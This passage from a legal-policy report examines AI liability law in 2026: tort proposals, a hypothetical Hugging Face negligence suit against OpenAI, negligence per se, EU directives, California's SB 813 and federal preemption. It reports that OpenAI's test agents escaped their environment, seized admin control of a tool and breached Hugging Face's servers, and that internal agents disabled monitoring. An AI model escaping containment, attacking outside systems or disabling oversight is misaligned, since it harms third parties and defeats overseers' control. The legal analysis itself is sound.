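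Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI* (2026) shows how lawyers now plead such a case. It lists claims for strict liability and negligence, each based on both defective design and failure to warn, and for violation of the Unfair Competition Law. Suing on all of them makes sense because it is unclear whether a court will treat ChatGPT as a product. In *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a California court put several of the suits before a single judge. OpenAI supported this, while the Raines and First County Bank opposed it. One judge can settle the common questions once, but every family has to wait for the answers.

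These cases matter less for catastrophic risk than their number suggests. The speech defence hardly arises when an agent breaks into a server, because that isn't expressing an idea. The defence would be relevant again if a model gave a terrorist written instructions for a weapon. The young people who died in the Garcia, Lacey and Raine cases were users whom the companies could have warned, whereas Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's tests.

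### Liability as the main tool or as a stopgap

Scholars who agree that existing law applies to AI companies disagree about how much to expect from it. The law professor Gabriel Weil wants liability to be the main instrument. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he argues that if a company must pay for the harm it causes, it will look for the best precautions itself. This is an advantage when officials do not yet know what those precautions are. He wants courts to treat the development of advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting, so that strict liability applies.

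Weil knows that a company cannot pay for a disaster larger than its assets and insurance, which is the gap in Shavell's framework. His solution is punitive damages, meaning money a court awards to punish or deter on top of compensation. When a smaller accident shows that a company has been running a risk of disaster, the court would charge it for the part of that risk that nobody could ever pay for:

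punitive damages = (chance of disaster × harm nobody could pay for) ÷ chance of the smaller accident

Suppose a developer takes a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, and it and its insurers could pay only $20 billion. The expected harm they could not pay for is $980 million (one thousandth of $980 billion). If the same carelessness had a 10% chance of causing a smaller accident first, the court should award $9.8 billion ($980 million divided by 10%) when that accident happens. The company would then expect to pay for the whole risk and would have a reason to reduce it.

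This would solve the problem in theory, but American law makes it very hard to do. If the smaller accident cost the victim $10 million, the punitive award would be 980 times the compensation, and the US Supreme Court held in 2003 that few awards above a single-digit ratio are constitutional. Courts may consider the harm that could have happened, which leaves some room for Weil's proposal. California also requires clear evidence of malice, fraud or oppression, which Weil would not require. The jury would also have to estimate the chance of disaster. If it chose 1 in 10,000, the right award would fall to $0.98 billion, and no evidence could show which estimate was correct.

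In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024), Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see tort law as a way to fill gaps until regulation arrives. Lawsuits can give developers some reason to be careful, but judges and juries are not experts in AI, they act after the harm, and damages from the largest disasters would bankrupt the defendant.

Ramakrishnan, who teaches at Yale Law School, has also proposed applying product liability law's malfunction doctrine to AI. Under that doctrine, if a new television catches fire in normal use, the owner can ask a jury to infer that it was defective without identifying the faulty part. This would help people harmed by an AI model, because even the model's developer often cannot explain its behavior.

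### If Hugging Face sued

A negligence suit by Hugging Face would be a good test of these proposals, since many of the facts are already public. Hugging Face would have to prove that OpenAI owed it a duty of care, that OpenAI breached the duty, and that the breach caused damage.

Duty should be the easiest part. California law requires people to take reasonable care not to injure others, and a developer testing how well its models can hack can foresee that they may hack someone. The state's supreme court limited this duty in 2019, when it ruled that businesses near a huge gas leak could not sue in negligence for purely financial losses. Hugging Face could argue that the agents interfered with its own servers, but a customer who only lost a day's work while those servers were being repaired would probably have no claim.

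The evidence of breach is unusually good, if the dates in LASST's complaint are right. Agents first reached the internet by 26 May through a software tool inside the test environment, and they took administrator control of the tool on 26 June. OpenAI took the tool offline on 5 July and restarted the tests on 7 July. The agents soon built a new message board, and within four days they had gained access to Hugging Face's systems.

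OpenAI could fairly defend switching off the filters that stop models from hacking, because a test of how dangerous a model is has to let the model try to hack, and regulators want developers to run such tests. The restart is much harder to defend, because a jury could find that two days was too little time to fix an environment the agents had already escaped from.

Under Weil's strict liability, none of this would matter, and Hugging Face could avoid the most expensive part of the trial. Van der Merwe and colleagues would prefer a regulator to decide beforehand how securely developers must confine such tests. A jury's verdict would apply to one set of facts, and other companies would have to guess what it meant for them.

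The malfunction doctrine fits awkwardly here, although the agents did something nobody had told them to do. Product liability covers products that a company supplies to others, and OpenAI was using its own models in its own laboratory, at least one of which had never been on sale. Negligence law has a similar rule for accidents that do not ordinarily happen without carelessness. English judges applied it in 1863 to a case in which a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window onto a pedestrian. Hugging Face might rely on this rule, but a court would need some idea of how often agents escape from a carefully built environment. Four leading companies have now had such incidents, and a lawyer could use them to argue either that carelessness is widespread or that care is not enough to prevent escapes.

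Causation looks simple here because both companies kept logs, OpenAI has said that its models carried out the attack, and section 1714.46 bars the defense that the agents acted autonomously. OpenAI could point out that the agents used leaked Hugging Face credentials and exploited flaws in Hugging Face's servers, but in California that would reduce the compensation without defeating the claim. Few catastrophes would be this easy to trace. If a criminal used a model to help make a pathogen, the victims would have to show that the model's help made a difference, and the developer would blame the criminal.

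Damages are the weakest part of the case. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion within days and lost no customer data, so it could probably claim little more than the cost of investigating the attack and repairing its systems. This may be one reason it has not sued. Small damages are also a serious problem for Weil's approach, because a court can use a near miss to make a company pay for the risk of disaster only if the victim sues. An attorney general can sue without having lost anything, so Bonta's suit can reach conduct that private tort suits would probably have missed.

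The case is also a problem for the stopgap view. Van der Merwe and colleagues expected tort law to serve until regulation arrived. California already had regulation, but it did not cover the attack, and a public official then turned to the older law. Legislators will leave gaps in any statute they write, so general law will have to keep filling them.

### The cost of knowing

Ramakrishnan also warns that liability can discourage developers from investigating risks. Thorough testing creates records that a plaintiff can use to show that the company knew of a danger.

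Events since July show how this could happen. LASST took much of its account from the technical reports that OpenAI and METR published on 26 August. California's most striking figure, 80 losses of control, came from OpenAI. Bonta also cites the company's October disclosure that agents it used internally had been able to disable monitoring, and research it published a month later on why more capable models are harder to supervise. The companies' lawyers will have noticed that much of the case against OpenAI came from candid disclosures.

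The effect does not appear to have been large so far. OpenAI published both the October disclosure and the research after receiving the state's subpoena. Staying ignorant would also be a poor defence, because a company can be negligent over risks it should have known about as well as those it did know about. But Bonta accuses OpenAI of refusing to describe all the incidents it knows about. A company might do that because it feared that each one would become another violation in court, or because it had something to hide.

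### The case for using what exists

Zephyr Teachout, a law professor at Fordham University, has argued for using existing law against AI companies. Events in 2026 support her argument on speed and coverage. Within five months of the attack, a state had sued over conduct that its new statute did not require anyone to report, and a federal agency had demanded documents without asking Congress for new powers. California took a year to replace its vetoed frontier AI bill, and the replacement's reporting rule still would not have covered the agents' other targets, including RubyGems and the government databases mentioned in Bonta's complaint, if nobody was hurt.

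Her argument is weaker on results. By 17 November, the suits over the Hugging Face attack had produced no order, penalty or payment, and the lead paint case shows how long a nuisance claim can take when the defendant can afford to fight it. AI companies may release several generations of models in that time. A judge could act sooner by issuing a temporary order like the one Florida has requested, but would have to decide what counts as a safe test environment without an official standard and before hearing most of the evidence.

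## Statutes that change liability law

The judge in California's suit against OpenAI has no official standard for a safe test environment. A legislature could set one and still leave the case to the courts. It could also make such suits easier to win, protect developers who accept outside checks, or remove claims that people can bring today. Such laws combine existing law with new law, because they keep the ordinary lawsuit but change its rules by statute.

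### When breaking a statute counts as negligence

Under the rule of negligence per se, breaking a safety law without an excuse is negligence in itself, because the legislature has already decided what care requires. New York's highest court applied the rule in *Martin v. Herzog* (1920), a case about a man who died when the horse-drawn buggy he was driving after dark collided with a car. State law required lights on the buggy, and it had none. The trial judge had let the jury decide whether that was careless, but the high court held that it was negligence unless there was an excuse.

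California has a softer version in section 669 of its Evidence Code. A court presumes that the defendant was negligent if four things are true:

- the defendant broke a statute or regulation
- the violation caused the injury
- the rule was meant to prevent that kind of injury
- the victim is one of the people it was meant to protect.

The defendant can still win by showing that it did what a reasonable person trying to obey the law would have done.

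The third condition can defeat a claim that looks strong. In the English case *Gorris v. Scott* (1874), a shipowner carried sheep on deck without the pens the law required, and a storm washed the sheep overboard. Their owner lost the case because the rule about pens was meant to stop disease from spreading.

Suppose a large developer promises in its published safety framework to monitor its agents constantly, then fails to do so. The agents escape and shut down a hospital's computers, and a patient dies. SB 53 requires the company to follow its framework, so the family can show a violation. But the act is about catastrophic risk, and the company would argue that it wasn't meant to prevent a single death, just as the disease law in the sheep case wasn't meant to prevent drowning. The family could reply, as in the dispute over reporting the Hugging Face attack, that the act names unsupervised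 cyberattacks as a danger. A court could decide either way. If the family lost this argument, it could still sue for ordinary negligence and use the broken promise as evidence.

Negligence per se lets experts set the standard once, before an accident, and every later victim can rely on it. That answers the worry that juries know too little about AI. However, its value depends on the statute. SB 53 lets each company write its own framework, so a company that promised constant monitoring would be worse off in court than a rival that promised very little. State minimum standards, which Newsom's administration recommended in November, would remove that problem.

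A weak safety statute does little to reduce a company's liability. American courts usually treat compliance as evidence of care, but a jury can still find that a careful company would have done more.

### Dropping or easing the proof of fault

Rhode Island's bill S0358 went further than negligence per se. According to AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025), it would have made developers liable to people who were not using the model whenever the model did something that would count as negligent or intentional if a person had done it. Courts would also have presumed that the model had whatever state of mind the claim required. The bill did not become law in 2025.

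Under such a law, Hugging Face would have a much simpler case. A person who broke into its servers with leaked credentials would be liable, so OpenAI would be too, no matter how well it had built its test environment. The presumption would also help with claims that require proof of knowledge, which is the main obstacle for the nonprofit suing OpenAI under California's computer crime law.

AI Frontiers argues that it is too early for such statutes, because judges without technical expertise could accidentally shape AI development and small companies can't afford a compliance team for each state's rules. The second objection is stronger. Strict liability is easier for a judge to apply than negligence, because the judge doesn't have to assess the developer's precautions. Its main drawback is that careful companies must also pay for harm they cause, which may drive out small developers whose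 work is valuable.

California made a smaller change of this kind by barring the defence that an AI acted autonomously. The state's Senate Judiciary Committee presented the bill as a response to concerns that existing law might not handle AI's complexity well.

### The liability bills in Congress

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would create a federal product liability claim for harm caused by AI, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*. The bill would settle whether a chatbot is a product or a service, a question the *Garcia* settlement left open. Victims would still have to show a lack of reasonable care for at least some claims. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) predicts that the bill would set back American AI and the economy.

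Hawley returned to the subject after the Hugging Face attack, at a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026. He summarized the principle as "If you break it, you pay for it" (quoted in Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), his new bill would make developers liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. It would also clarify that criminal penalties for hacking apply to AI companies and to users who deploy agents to commit crimes. Roll Call described the bill as upcoming, but Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reported the same day that Hawley and Chris Murphy had introduced it.

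The word "reckless" matters because a company is negligent if it should have known about a danger, but usually reckless only if it knew of a serious one and carried on. OpenAI's decision to restart its tests two days after taking the compromised tool offline might count as reckless. A first escape that nobody had foreseen would not, even if a careful engineer would have prevented it. Stanciuc instead describes the bill as creating a duty to reasonably restrict hacking abilities, which is close to ordinary negligence.

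If the bill preserves state claims, its recklessness standard would not hurt victims, who would gain a second way to sue. But if courts read the bill as the only remedy for AI hacking, people harmed by ordinary carelessness would lose a claim they have now. The AI LEAD Act addresses this by displacing state law only where it conflicts with the Act, as Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* notes.

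Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the hearing that the common law was flexible enough to handle AI, and also urged Congress to adopt strict liability. These positions are compatible because strict liability is an old common-law rule, and with legislation victims would not have to wait for fifty state court systems to decide whether to apply it. Lori Trahan's October draft takes that approach. Most of Hawley's Republican colleagues at the hearing were more worried about falling behind China. Congress had enacted none of these proposals by early December.

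### The European Union's two directives

Europe considered the two main ways to make liability claims easier for victims to win, strict liability and presumptions about proof. It kept strict liability but dropped most of the presumptions.

The revised Product Liability Directive of 2024 applies to products that companies put on the market from 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product. A claimant must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the company refuses. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right.

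If a woman in Lyon installs an AI agent to tidy her computer and it deletes her family photographs, she can claim the cost of recovering them under the directive. If the provider won't hand over the agent's logs, the court can presume that the agent was defective. A small firm that loses its order book in the same way has no claim, because the directive compensates only individuals and excludes data used for work. A claim by Hugging Face would fail for the same reason, and also because OpenAI was testing its agents rather than supplying them to anyone.

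The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in September 2022, would have helped businesses as well as individuals bring claims based on fault. If a claimant showed that a company had broken a duty meant to prevent the harm, and that the breach had probably influenced the AI's behaviour, a court could have presumed that the breach caused that behaviour. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law.

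The parties that support Commission president Ursula von der Leyen split over AI liability rules in the European Parliament on 22 October 2026, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants a liability act that covers testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. The division does not quite follow party lines. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute counts Axel Voss, also from the centre-right, among the members who see gaps in the law.

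Kokalari is right that the AI Act covers the conduct, and since August the Commission has been able to fine developers for it. But a fine does not compensate anyone, so a European firm in Hugging Face's position would have to rely on its own country's negligence law. Reviving the 2022 text unchanged would not help such a firm much. The Commission wrote it two months before ChatGPT came out, and its strongest provisions concerned AI in listed high-risk uses such as hiring. Van Sparrentak's version would fit the events of 2026 better, but only the Commission can formally propose it, and the debate did not lead to a proposal.

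### A safe harbour for developers who pass a review

Under an early version of California's SB 813, from March 2025, the attorney general would have designated private organisations to certify AI models and applications. If a certified system injured someone or damaged property, its certificate would have been a complete defence to a lawsuit, except for intentional misconduct. The bill's sponsor, a group called Fathom, hoped to become one of the certifiers.

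Academics who supported the bill argued that AI changes too quickly for a traditional agency to keep up, while independent experts could revise their standards continually. Developers would submit to these standards voluntarily because the reward was large.

Consumer lawyers and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed SB 813 for different reasons. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) set out the main objection with an example in which a company buys certified software for its self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems, and sends the cars out anyway. One kills a pedestrian, and the family can't sue the developer or the company. The committee also expected certifiers to compete for clients by lowering their standards.

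An example with invented numbers shows how both sides could be right. An accident has a 2% chance of happening and would cause $1 billion of harm. Because victims manage to sue only half the time, the developer expects to pay $10 million. Certification, with the repairs it requires, costs $8 million and lowers the chance of an accident to 1%. It would save the developer only $5 million without a shield, so the developer would decline it, but $10 million with full immunity, which is enough to make it worthwhile.

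A year later, the developer finds a new flaw that adds half a percentage point to the chance. Repairing it costs $1 million. Without a shield, the developer would expect to pay $2.5 million more in damages if it left the flaw alone, so it makes the repair. The certified developer would owe no damages whether or not it made the repair.

| | No shield | Immunity for certified systems |
|---|---|---|
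| Cost of precautions in the first year | $0 | $8 million |
| Expected harm | $20 million | $10 million |
| Total cost to society | $20 million | $18 million |
| Does the developer repair the new flaw? | Yes, for $1 million | No |
| Expected harm after the flaw appears | $20 million | $15 million |
| Total cost to society, including precautions | $21 million | $23 million |

So the liability shield is better while the certificate covers the real dangers, but worse once a new danger appears. A certifier could withdraw the certificate only if it learned of the danger, and the developer would have a reason not to disclose it. This is a serious defect because AI changes so quickly.

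In April 2025 the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to weaken the immunity to a presumption that a certified developer had taken due care, which a plaintiff could rebut with evidence. The presumption would have changed little, since a plaintiff in a negligence case already has to produce evidence of carelessness. By July 2026, when the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed the bill in *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), the bill no longer included any liability protection. It instead proposed a seven-member state commission to set standards, which the Chamber of Commerce thought was too small for so wide a field.

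The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), has no commission either. The state's Government Operations Agency must decide by January 2028 how to designate independent verification organisations, which assess the risks of AI systems. Developers do not have to hire one, but they can do so at market rates as long as the payment does not depend on the result. In a later lawsuit, an audit that followed a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Failing to meet a standard does not create liability by itself, which probably prevents plaintiffs from using the standards to establish negligence per se.

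The law takes effect in January 2027. Its rule on audits is close to existing court practice, as the Consumer Attorneys of California had described it to the Senate committee. Victims keep all their claims, but developers have much less reason to volunteer for audits. Illinois avoided this problem by making audits compulsory.

### When federal law removes state claims

Congress can also displace state law, and in some fields a weak federal rule has blocked stronger state-law claims. Rose Cipollone, a smoker with lung cancer, sued three tobacco companies. A federal act of 1969 had fixed the wording of the warning on cigarette packs and barred states from imposing other "requirements" on cigarette advertising. In *Cipollone v. Liggett Group* (1992), the Supreme Court held that an award of damages could be such a requirement. Smokers could no longer claim that the companies' advertising after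 1969 should have carried stronger warnings, although they could still sue for fraud.

The depth of federal review can affect whether patients can sue over a medical device. Charles Riegel needed emergency surgery in 1996 after a catheter burst in his coronary artery. The Food and Drug Administration had approved the catheter through its most demanding process, which takes about 1,200 hours per device, and in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) the Supreme Court threw out his claims. Twelve years earlier, it had allowed a suit over a pacemaker that reached the market through a much lighter review, averaging 20 hours. Even after *Riegel*, patients can sue if the manufacturer broke the federal rules.

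Legislators often add a savings clause to preserve other law, but the clause does not always protect a lawsuit. The federal car safety act stated that meeting a standard "does not exempt any person from any liability under common law". Alexis Geier, who was hurt when her 1987 Honda hit a tree, argued that the car should have had an airbag. Federal regulators had deliberately let manufacturers choose among several safety devices, and in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000) the Supreme Court ruled five to four that federal law barred her claim because it would defeat that choice. But in 2011 the court allowed a suit over a seat belt because giving manufacturers a choice of belt had not been an important federal aim.

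The best argument for preemption is that a statute can replace the lawsuits it blocks with a better way to compensate people. In the 1980s, lawsuits were driving manufacturers out of the vaccine market. In 1986, Congress restricted those suits and created a fund that pays injured people without proof of fault. The fund has since paid more than $5 billion.

The main preemption proposals for AI differ in how much they would leave standing.

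| Proposal | State laws written for AI | Ordinary lawsuits | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium in the House budget bill, 2025 | Mostly blocked for ten years | Disputed | The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025 |
| White House framework, March 2026 | Displaced if they regulate AI development or impose "undue burdens" | Mostly kept, with limits on liability for other people's crimes | Recommendations that Congress has not enacted |
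| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Blocked for three years if they specifically regulate development | Kept | Discussion draft |

A Senate Commerce Committee document on the moratorium used the same reasoning as *Cipollone*. It warned that courts would treat damages suits as a form of regulation, so a family could not sue over a pedestrian killed by a self-driving car. The warning may have been too strong, because the bill had exceptions for general laws, but families would first have had to litigate whether those exceptions covered their suits.

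The White House framework would shield developers from state penalties when someone else misuses their models. *Takeaways from the White House’s Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Cooper, Weaver et al., 2026) compares this with a 2005 federal law that protects gun manufacturers from suits over crimes committed with their products. That law has an exception for manufacturers that knowingly break laws on sales or marketing. Families of the Sandy Hook school shooting victims used the exception to sue Remington under Connecticut's unfair trade practices act, and Remington's insurers paid $73 million in 2022. General consumer law could therefore still be used despite a strong shield, though only after years of argument about the exception.

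The framework would probably not have protected OpenAI in July, because no outsider misused its models. Cooper and colleagues note that the framework contains little about AI that acts without human authority. It would also let states keep enforcing general consumer protection law, which is the basis of much of Bonta's case. The advice against "open-ended liability" is harder to assess, because the White House did not define the term. The advice could rule out strict liability, or punitive damages of the kind Gabriel Weil proposes.

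Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released the Great American AI Act as a bipartisan draft in June. They argue for a single national rule because the risks of AI "don't stop at state lines" (quoted in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026). Trahan's office (2026) emphasises that people could still bring common-law and product liability claims. The draft is stricter than SB 53 on outside audits, which SB 53 does not require. Large developers would need a licensed outside body to check them twice a year.

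Americans for Responsible Innovation's *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* (2026) objects to the distinction between developing a model and deploying it, because developers do the core safety work before release. The Hugging Face attack supports the objection, since it happened during testing. Under the draft, California could probably not pass the stronger testing rules that Newsom's administration recommended until the three years were over. Plaintiffs might also be unable to use a breach of SB 53 to establish negligence per se. Ordinary negligence claims would formally survive, but if a federal standard deliberately let developers choose how to confine their agents, a company could cite *Geier* to argue that a jury had no power to penalise its choice.

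The White House asked Congress to turn its framework into law by the end of 2026, but it has not won over all Republicans. In March, more than 50 Republican state legislators signed a letter asking the White House to stop trying to block state AI laws. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican who had helped defeat the moratorium, declined to endorse the framework. Any bill that Congress does not pass by 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.
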